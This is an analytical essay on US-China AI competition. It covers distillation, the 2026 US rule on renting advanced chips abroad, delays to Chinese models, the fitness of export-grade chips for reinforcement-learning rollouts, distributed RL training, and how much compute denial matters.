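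In an early example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

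Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Eight agencies included it in a policy package in January 2026. The documents do not instruct companies to distill American models.

All this is good evidence that distillation is common in China and that researchers often discuss it openly. It is much weaker evidence about distillation in frontier models, because the published projects are small and mostly produce specialised or smaller models. A company that trained its flagship on millions of a rival's answers would have little reason to publish the details.

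The American official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrower gap gave no measurement, and neither did the two people who disagreed. Both sides could also be right about the facts and still disagree about the "main reason". Suppose Chinese models gain 15 points a year on some scale and American models gain 12, so the gap narrows by 3 points a year. If distillation contributes 3 of the 15 points, the gap would stop narrowing without it, even though it accounts for only a fifth of Chinese progress. The same is true of any other cause that contributes 3 points.

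Ivanov's analysis of open reasoning models doesn't show how much distillation contributed to their progress either. Pretraining loss explains half of that progress, and distillation is only one of several causes of the rest. Text written by stronger models may also have improved pretraining.

### The rule on rented computing

For years, American export controls covered chips but not their rental. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent advanced chips that someone else owned, even after November 2023, when BIS began requiring a licence to ship such chips to their subsidiaries abroad.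 BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this gap. Like the older controls, the rule is meant to keep American chips from being used to train advanced models for companies based in "countries of concern". When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

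The rule applies to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the centre will supply such companies with a "significant" amount of computing. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. A licence is also needed if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit.

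That limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

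Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Much of the rule's force comes from this threat, because a data centre that loses access to new American chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporters meet reporting requirements. BIS threatens import restrictions and stricter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

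### What the rule leaves open

Under the rule, BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could approve most of the existing business or almost none of it.

The rule also permits computing below the limit. The table lists estimates of how long several earlier projects would take on 750 H100s, assuming the H800s that DeepSeek used are as fast as H100s.

| Project | GPU-hours | Time on 750 chips |
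|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero and R1 | 147,000 | 8 days |
| Meta's ScaleRL experiments | 400,000 | 22 days |
| Full training of DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 5 months |
| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 30% utilization | about 9 million | 17 months |

A developer could thus repeat R1's training runs within the limit, but it couldn't pretrain a current flagship model in a useful time or match the largest RL runs. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, more than 250 times as many as the developer could use within the limit.

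BIS adds together the computing at "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS would count them together, and expects the limit and the method of adding sites together to be important subjects for public comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so both could still change.

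The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. Data centre operators and regulators will have to distinguish this work from training language models, although both can run on the same chips.

Data centres inside the United States also seem to fall outside the new requirement, because it applies to exports and to transfers within other countries. A Chinese company might still rent chips in an American provider's domestic data centres, where the US government could monitor or stop the service more easily.

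Sales to China come under a separate policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. BIS could therefore refuse to let a Chinese developer rent a large number of chips in Malaysia but allow it to buy H200s for use in China.

The legality of past rentals is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster finds that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about data centres that served Chinese companies before November. If BIS treats some of that business as a violation, data centres may turn away Chinese customers even where the new rule would allow the work.

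### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but had not finished training it by 26 November. One person told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

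Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models, and Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. A person familiar with the company also said that safeguards had slowed its work.

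Several news outlets carried these accounts, but nearly all of them repeat the same Reuters story, so they don't confirm one another. Reuters's sources seem to know the companies' plans, so they are useful witnesses that Z.ai missed a date, but they are less reliable on why. A developer may prefer to blame outside restrictions for a delay that had internal causes. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai had been building on, and training a much larger model often causes delays by itself.

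The overseas computing rule can hardly have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its November date. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its story, and data centres already serving Chinese customers had until February to get licences, although they may have become cautious before it took effect. The delay so far is therefore evidence about the safeguards and perhaps the model's size, while the sources' comments about the rule are a forecast.

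Moonshot's forecast also assumes that it will lose all its overseas computing, but BIS may grant licences, and Moonshot can still use data centres that supply Chinese companies with less than the limit. According to Constantin, the company is now trying harder to find data centres to rent from in Europe, and it also intends to turn to chipmakers in China. It is unknown how much of the lost computing these would replace, and European data centres also need a licence to supply more than the limit.

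Doubling the time between Kimi releases would less than double Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier. Suppose each Kimi model is four months behind the best American model on the day of its release. With six months between releases, the lag grows to ten months before the next model comes out, and averages seven. With a year between releases, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. This three-month increase in the average assumes that each new model is still only four months behind at release. The increase would be larger if the shortage of compute also made the models weaker.

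Both companies have found partial substitutes. Moonshot has begun distilling from Google and Meta models, whose latest releases made them attractive alternatives. Unless other developers of strong models adopt similar safeguards, restrictions by OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore mainly change which models followers distill from, rather than end distillation. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says can match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters because of a new design. If the company's claim is right, better algorithms offset some of the effect of the delay.

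Z.ai also depends less on overseas chips. It has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Z.ai and Moonshot should slow down by similar amounts in 2027 if safeguards are the main problem, but Moonshot should slow down more if rented computing matters more. The comparison will be rough because Z.ai's plans also seem to depend on the American rule.

The two restrictions probably do more together than either would alone. Based on the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's 32B model, a trailing lab that can no longer distill from a stronger model would need four to ten times more chip time to get the same result through RL, just as it was losing access to chips.

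Rental prices offer a little evidence, independent of anonymous sources, that Chinese companies had begun to rent less. An hour on Nvidia's B300 chip cost $7.72 at the end of October. The price had fallen 7% to $7.19 when The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand. The fall is small and could have other causes.

### How large the compute gap could become

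In its December scenarios, Rhodium Group compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, so the ratio describes the two countries' resources, not those of their leading developers.

In the scenario Rhodium calls transactional, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the largest American cloud providers. In the other scenario, the government strictly enforces the limits on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

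| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without strict enforcement, Rhodium estimates a sixfold gap in 2027 under the second scenario. If the American total stayed the same, doubling the gap would halve Chinese firms' compute, so rented chips, smuggled chips and H200s would have supplied about half of their total that year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how effective enforcement is, which is hard to predict.

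By 2030 China's own production matters at least as much. Strict enforcement leaves a gap more than three times as large as the transactional policy does if that production stays weak, but less than twice as large if it is strong.

Rhodium varies American policy and Chinese production separately, but the policy may affect production. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips. If strict enforcement led to strong Chinese production and a transactional policy led to weak production, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold either way, though strict enforcement would still produce a much larger gap in 2027. However, Rhodium expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance whichever policy the United States chooses.

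Advocates of strict enforcement, including Anthropic, care most about the next few years. They argue that AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI, so the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in compute. If they are right, the size of that lead in 2027 could matter far more than its size in 2030. If progress stays gradual, temporarily widening the lead would be worth less.

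Rhodium thinks the US government will most likely take an inconsistent course between the two scenarios, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because who has influence in the White House keeps changing. The government's recent enforcement record is mixed. The Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American computing to Chinese customers, but reportedly paused the investigation and held up sanctions for months. On 23 November, after those reports became public, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List.

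## Export-grade chips and scattered clusters: the hardware reinforcement learning needs

Rhodium's ratios use each country's total compute, but a chip that is poor at pretraining can still be good at RL. Pretraining needs fast arithmetic and fast links among thousands of chips. Generating rollouts depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory, and developers can do it in a different data centre from the rest of the training. Nvidia's H20, designed to meet American export limits, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but in one test it generated maths rollouts almost as fast as the H800. Limits on arithmetic speed therefore restrict RL less than pretraining. The H20 does worse with agents that call tools many times, and very large models are harder to train across distant sites.

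### Why a slower chip can write as fast

Each time a chip reads the model's parameters from memory, it can generate one token for every rollout in a batch. For each rollout, it does about two operations per parameter, and a 16-bit parameter is two bytes, so it does about one operation per byte it reads. The last column of the table therefore also shows roughly how many rollouts a chip must generate at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed.

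| Chip | Operations per second (16-bit) | Memory | Memory speed | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 37 |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 206 |

The H20's specifications come from *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the H100's memory speed from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and the H200's memory size and speed from *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025).

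Long rollouts make memory speed matter even more, because the chip also has to read a separate KV cache for each one. Suppose eight chips share a 32-billion-parameter model, which takes 64 GB, and each rollout's cache takes 2.5 GB. Eight H100s have room for 230 rollouts and eight H20s for 281. When full, either kind of chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its memory for the next token, and the arithmetic takes less time than that. Because the H20s process more rollouts in the same time, they generate about 22% more tokens per second. They use 63% of their arithmetic speed, while the H100s use 8%.

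This helps explain why Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for RL than for pretraining. Some of the loss is idle time, which better software can reduce. But much of an H100's arithmetic capacity goes unused because its memory can't supply data fast enough, and a chip without that extra capacity would generate text nearly as fast.

### The H20 against the H800

In *AReaL-Hex* (2025), Yan, Jiang and colleagues measured the cost of RL on maths problems with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They assumed rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800. Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times better than the H800 at generating rollouts, while the H800 was 3.12 times better at updating the model.

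Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which together cost about the same, on two kinds of rollout. The next table converts both results into output per chip, which matters more than output per dollar to a developer that can't buy as many chips as it wants.

| Work | Better value for money | Output per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Writing maths rollouts (Yan and colleagues) | H20, 2.7 times | H20 about 95% of H800 |
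| Updating the model (Yan and colleagues) | H800, 3.1 times | H800 8.9 times H20 |
| Maths with a few tool calls (Gao and colleagues) | H20, 1.3–2 times | H800 1.5–2.4 times H20 |
| Game with 20–100 turns (Gao and colleagues) | H800, up to 1.9 times | H800 up to 5.7 times H20 |

The two studies disagree about how well a single H20 generates maths rollouts. Some of the difference may be because Gao's team measured the whole rollout, including time spent on tool calls, which extra chips can't shorten. In both studies, the H20 performed much better on maths rollouts than its arithmetic speed would suggest.

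A developer with both kinds of chip can give each the work that suits it. Yan and colleagues compared three clusters with roughly the same budget: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixture of 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished RL 1.5 to 2.7 times faster than the clusters with only one kind of chip. A Chinese developer that bought H800s before the October 2023 rule could therefore get more from them by adding H20s.

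Agents with many turns are different because each tool result or change in the game adds text for the model to process. The chip can process many tokens of existing text at once, as in pretraining, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. This explains the H800's large lead in the game. Gao and colleagues found that the agent tasks on their production clusters mostly had either fewer than 5 turns or more than 10, so an H20 would suit some of them much better than others.

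Agents also spend time waiting for the software they work on. When Gao's team trained an 8B model to repair software on 32 H800s, writing and reading took 54% of an average 366-second round, updating the model took 23%, and preparing the test environments took 15%. Rounds in which an environment failed averaged 513 seconds. These environments run on ordinary processors, which controls on AI chips mostly don't cover.

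### The rules for the H20 and H200

The United States halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia disclosed that April that the restriction covered any chip matching the H20's memory or link speed, so American officials knew that more than arithmetic speed mattered.

The H200 is a better chip for both stages of training. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and reads its memory 1.4 times as fast. President Trump agreed in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and case-by-case licensing began in January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

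In July an American official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but required it to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

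Beijing then became the main obstacle. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The chips in Hong Kong were about three times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

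On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping China licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and H200. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. AsiaOne notes that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December, Chinese companies can still use the chips they have but can't count on getting more from Nvidia.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing sets its limit in total processing performance, which doesn't count memory speed. An H20's total is 148 × 16, or 2,368, so the limit of 12 million equals about 5,000 H20s or 750 H100s. The H20s would have eight times the H100s' total memory speed. If a data centre abroad could get that many H20s, it could supply far more rollouts within the limit than it could with 750 H100s.

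### RL on Huawei's chips

Huawei has published software for running RL on its Ascend chips and has reported using them for RL on its own Pangu models. Chinese chips can therefore do this work. But there seem to be no independent measurements of their speed or cost in RL, so it is unclear how many Nvidia chips they could replace.

Chinese-made chips would probably be most useful for rollouts. DeepSeek expects Ascend systems to help it serve users, which is much the same work as generating rollouts, and any chips that do this work free Nvidia chips to update the model. One risk is that different chips can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Such mismatches held back the training of MiniMax's M1 even on Nvidia chips. China also needs fast memory to make chips that are good at generating rollouts, and the United States has restricted sales of such memory to China since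 December 2024.

### Rollouts on machines around the world

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, ran the best-known test of RL across distant machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used RL to train Alibaba's QwQ-32B further on maths and programming. Volunteers' machines around the world generated the rollouts, and one central cluster updated the model. Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much compute as updating the model, so scattered machines could supply more than 80% of the compute.

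After each round of updates, the cluster sent out 62 GB of new weights (the model's parameters), which took 14 minutes on average. The volunteers' machines generated rollouts and returned them, and validators checked a random sample to confirm that the machines had run the right model. In the experiment with shorter answers, a full batch was ready 22 minutes after the weights arrived. The cluster took about as long to process a batch, so it could work on one while the volunteers' machines generated the next.

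Because of this overlap, the rollouts came from weights at least two rounds old. The team had first tested whether old weights did any harm by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different delays. Even with a delay of four rounds, its reward rose as quickly as with none. This is encouraging, but the model was small and its context was limited to about 2,000 tokens.

The 32B model improved only slightly over QwQ-32B.

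| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% | 81.5% |

Jaghouar and colleagues blame the small gains on the extensive RL that QwQ-32B had already received. They may be right, but they did not train the same 32B model in a single cluster for comparison. The experiment shows that scattered machines can supply the compute for an RL run, but not that a large model learns as much on them as it would in a single cluster.

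Prime Intellect used up to 512 H200s with fast data-centre links for its next model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 106-billion-parameter model scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME. That score is not evidence for RL across distant machines, because the chips had fast links and the base model and fine-tuning also contributed to the result. As Z.ai did in much the same way for GLM-5, the team let unfinished rollouts continue under new weights and discarded any that spanned too many versions.

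### Trillion-parameter models and long tasks

Spreading RL across volunteers' machines gets much harder as models grow. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so its weights alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Sending the weights at the average speed of the INTELLECT-2 broadcasts would take seven and a half hours. If each round still took 22 minutes, they would be about 20 rounds old on arrival.

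Developers can reduce both problems. To save memory, they can store most parameters as 4-bit numbers during rollouts, as DeepSeek did with V4. At that precision, a trillion parameters take up about 500 GB, which fits on a single server with eight H100s. Developers can also send less data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that RL changes most parameters too little to alter their 16-bit values, so developers can send only the values that changed without losing any accuracy. If 1% of a trillion parameters changed and each took six bytes to send, the update would be 60 GB, about the same size as INTELLECT-2's.

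Large companies can also use much faster connections than volunteers have. In a test with a 7B model, *StreamRL* (2025) moved the rollouts to 32 H20s in a separate data centre and kept the updates on H800s. This gave 23–31% more output for the same hardware cost. Over a dedicated link of 80 gigabits per second, sending even a 72B model's weights added less than 10 seconds to each round, under 2% of the total. At that speed, sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take a little over three minutes.

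ByteDance already has a system for this in production. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies buy chips in batches and install them in different places, so the chips best suited to rollouts may not be where the model is training. The system avoids repeated transfers over the slow connection between data centres, which cut the time that chips in a second data centre spent waiting for weights by up to a factor of 19. A handful of large data centres is therefore a more realistic way to spread frontier RL than thousands of small machines. This arrangement may also test the November rule, because officials would have to decide whether a site that receives weights and returns rollouts is "linked" to the site that trains on them.

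Very long tasks remain difficult even with fast connections. If new weights arrive every 20 minutes, a six-hour rollout spans 18 versions of the model, far more than the four-round delay Prime Intellect tested. The developer can update the model less often, train on older data, or discard the rollout. Separating rollouts from updates at least keeps the slowest task from delaying everything else, and Prime Intellect calls this the only practical way to scale RL to long agent tasks.

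### Chips for trial and error

A developer also needs chips for much more than its final runs, which took less than a quarter of research compute spending at all three companies that Denain and Wu studied. The companies' total spending ranged from $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai to about $5 billion at OpenAI.

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs because they can learn from the leader's experiments. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's higher share may also come from its Hailuo video models. Without them, the estimate falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. Three companies are too few to show how much experimentation a follower can avoid.

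RL probably needs at least as much trial and error as pretraining, given that the Olmo team spent more than 90% of its RL GPU-hours before the final runs. Prime Intellect's work on INTELLECT-2 shows why. A 7B model barely improved until the team removed the problems that were too easy or too hard. All the team's trial runs eventually collapsed, and it had to limit how far each update could move the model. It also had to turn off a standard tool for speeding up the software because the tool also caused collapses.

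Small experiments are easy to spread across sites because they don't depend on one another. A developer with 750 chips has 18,000 GPU-hours a day, enough for four tests of the size Meta used to compare single design choices. But small tests can miss problems that appear only in large models. Prime Intellect's smaller models trained stably on the same maths problems that made its 32B models increasingly unstable. A developer short of chips may therefore not discover such a fault until its main run.

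## Does denied compute matter more or less when reinforcement learning dominates?

The harm compute denial does to a follower depends on what the follower lacks. With an equally good base model but a tenth of the leader's RL compute, it would probably trail by only a few months. With a tenth of the leader's compute overall, it would trail much further, mostly because its base model would be weaker. A follower could easily match the leader's RL when RL took 1% of the leader's training budget, but it can't when RL takes half. Denial therefore probably matters more now than it did when DeepSeek released R1. It may affect how much a follower can use its models and how fast it can do research more than it affects the test scores of the follower's best model.

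### What a tenfold deficit costs

The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the leader and the follower use the same algorithms and training problems.

Suppose first that the follower has the leader's base model but a tenth of its RL compute. The follower would score about 16 points lower on AIME, going by the slope Ord read from OpenAI's charts. By his estimates, six tenfold increases in RL compute improve performance as much as two tenfold increases in pretraining compute, so having a tenth of the RL compute is like having 2.2 times less pretraining compute (10<sup>2/6</sup>). The follower could make up the difference by using about three times as much inference compute for every answer.

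These figures depend on RL's slope being as shallow as Ord thinks. If newer algorithms have doubled the slope, the same deficit lowers the follower's score by about 33 points, and the follower needs ten times as much inference compute per answer to make up for it. Better RL algorithms can thus make a shortage of RL compute more damaging.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's pretraining and RL compute is much worse off than one short only of RL compute. On OpenAI's charts, a tenfold cut in RL compute roughly halves the odds of a correct answer. By Ord's rates, a tenfold cut in pretraining compute has the same effect as three successive tenfold cuts in RL compute, so it divides the odds by about eight. If the leader solves 90% of problems, a follower short only of RL compute solves 82%, and a follower short of both solves 36%. The follower short of both would need 100 times as much inference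 compute per answer to catch up.

On Meta's ScaleRL curve, how many points a follower loses by having less compute depends on how far along the curve it is. The table uses the earlier example, with a starting score of 25%, a ceiling of 61% and *B* = 2. The leader has ten times the follower's RL compute in every row.

| Follower's RL compute | Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap, as a share of the possible gain |
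|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the midpoint | 25% | 43% | 49% |
| About a third of the midpoint | 28% | 58% | 82% |
| At the midpoint | 43% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten times the midpoint | 61% | 61% | 1% |

A tenfold compute deficit can therefore eliminate most of the possible gain or almost none of it. But a leader near its ceiling has good reason to switch to a larger base model, which raised the ceiling from 61% to 71% in Meta's experiments. A follower without enough compute for the larger model would trail by 10 points, however much RL it did on the smaller one.

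The chess results allow a rough estimate for a follower with a tenth of the leader's total budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best RL share rose from about 20% to 28% as budgets grew. If the best share is 28% for the leader and 24% for the follower, the leader has about 12 times as much RL compute and 9.5 times as much pretraining compute.

Under the team's fitted formulas, that much less pretraining raises the part of the loss that training can reduce by about 76%. If the leader's loss is 0.45, the follower's is about 0.48. After the same 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of RL, the leader would score 43% and the follower 31%. The weaker base model also improves less with more RL. If the leader gains 6 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, the follower gains about 5. The follower's smaller RL budget therefore lowers its score by another 5 points or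 so, to about 25%.

Roughly two-thirds of this 18-point gap comes from the weaker base model. With the leader's base model and a tenth of its RL compute, the follower would trail by only 6 points. The follower's flatter slope widens the gap by about a point each time both developers increase their RL compute tenfold.

### When a follower can match the leader's RL

A follower can move compute from pretraining to RL, but how much this helps depends on RL's share of the leader's budget. Suppose the leader has 100 units of training compute and the follower has 10.

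| RL's share of the leader's budget | Leader's RL | Follower's pretraining, if it matches the leader's RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 unit | 9 units |
| 5% | 5 units | 5 units |
| 10% | 10 units | None |
| 50% | 50 units | Can't match |

In the last row, even a follower that downloads a free base model and uses its whole budget for RL has only a fifth of the leader's RL compute. On Ord's slope, that shortfall lowers its AIME score by about 12 points.

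R1 was close to the second row, since its RL took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining. A developer with a tenth of the compute used for R1 and V3 together could have repeated R1's final RL runs with half of that tenth, provided it started from V3. Grok 4 belongs in the last row, if xAI's chart is right. The return to each unit of RL compute may be low in both cases, but a developer with much less compute could have matched the amount of RL only in R1's case.

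### Amodei's crossover point

Amodei made a similar argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, about a week after R1 came out. He wrote that R1, which many people took as proof that chip controls had failed, had appeared at a temporary "crossover point". RL for reasoning was so new that every developer was spending little on it, and raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore produce a good reasoning model if they started from a strong base model. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

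He also thought efficient training would not reduce the demand for chips. If a new method halves the cost of reaching a given score, companies tend to spend the same money, or more, to reach a higher one. He guessed that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold a year. By that standard, he saw V3's low cost as part of an existing trend, and he judged V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

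The crossover argument is easier to assess when the follower's compute deficit is converted into months. OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. At that pace, a follower with a tenth of the leader's RL compute is four months behind. In 2025 Epoch AI expected RL to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year if this pace continued. After that, it expected RL compute to grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about 20 months, so the same deficit would put the follower 20 months behind instead of four.

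Better algorithms shorten the delay. If compute and efficiency each grow fourfold a year for both developers, a follower with a tenth of the leader's total compute reaches the leader's current level in 10 months. If the shortfall is only in RL compute, and RL contributes a quarter of the progress, as Ord's rates imply, the follower trails by two and a half months. If the RL slope doubles, RL contributes two-fifths of the progress and the lag is four months.

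Amodei correctly predicted that RL spending would grow quickly. About six months later, xAI indicated that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. DeepSeek's RL budget rose to more than 10% of its pretraining cost by December 2025, and the company said it still had too little compute for RL.

But Chinese developers stayed competitive. MiniMax, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all produced strong reasoning models after R1. According to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Futurism, R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and the two countries' models then traded the lead several times. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, also describes the gap as narrowing dramatically in 2025.

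The Stanford figures come from Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, so the figures may miss differences on hard problems. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind and reports a clear American lead on tests that include long agent tasks. RL needs its longest and most compute-intensive rollouts for those tasks.

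By November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs led by six to nine months and that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute as China. After the restrictions on distillation and rented computing, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave a possible lag of up to nine months. These estimates are close to the 7 to 10 months that Amodei gave for V3, so the gap seems to have narrowed after R1 and then widened again, rather than growing steadily as he expected. But the estimates were made in different ways, so a change of a few months may not be real.

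At the growth rates above, a sevenfold deficit would mean a lag of about eight months, which is surprisingly close to Wang's estimate. The match could easily be a coincidence. The calculation ignores distillation, which should shorten the lag, and it treats all of a country's chips as if one developer used them.

It is also unclear how much compute export controls actually denied Chinese developers. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. Amodei had thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. If the estimate is right, Chinese progress since 2025 is weak evidence about what would happen under controls that worked.

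### Reasons denial might matter less

If RL has weak returns, a leader gains little from using its extra chips for RL. In his essay on inference and governance, Ord notes that xAI used about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on Grok 4's post-training and that the model's performance does not seem to have improved significantly. He calls this evidence inconclusive.

But weak returns to RL help a follower only if the leader has no better use for its compute. By Ord's own rates, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute, and OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026. A small advantage in reliability can also matter a lot on long tasks. On a 100-step task, if the chance of a fatal mistake at each step rises from 1% to 2%, the completion rate falls from 37% to 13%.

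Distillation lets a follower avoid much of the RL if somebody else has already trained the teacher model. The more compute the leader uses for RL, the more the follower can avoid using by copying the result, so chip controls depend more on safeguards against distillation as RL grows. Even without safeguards, distillation is limited because the follower has to wait for the leader's model, and training on answers alone is a poor way to learn long agent tasks.

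RL also works on hardware that is poor for pretraining, such as Nvidia's H20, and developers can generate rollouts in a separate data centre. The H20 is much slower at tasks with many turns, so this advantage shrinks as developers train more agents. Governments can change which chips they restrict. Amodei argued in his essay that the United States should ban the H20, which he described as less efficient for training but more efficient for generating text.

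A shortage of good training problems could also make chips less important. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or create enough hard, varied problems to keep scaling RL. If problems run out before chips do, a leader can't make full use of its extra chips. Cursor used 25 times more synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 than for Composer 2, which suggests that compute can partly solve this. Creating and testing such tasks takes compute, though nobody seems to have published how much.

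### Reasons denial might matter more

RL now seems to take a large share of training at some companies, which makes their RL harder for a follower to match. The public evidence for such large shares is thin and comes mostly from one xAI chart and from Cursor. These companies may also be doing too much RL. In the chess study, the best RL share stayed below a third, and scores changed little near that share. A follower that did less RL than a leader doing too much might lose very little.

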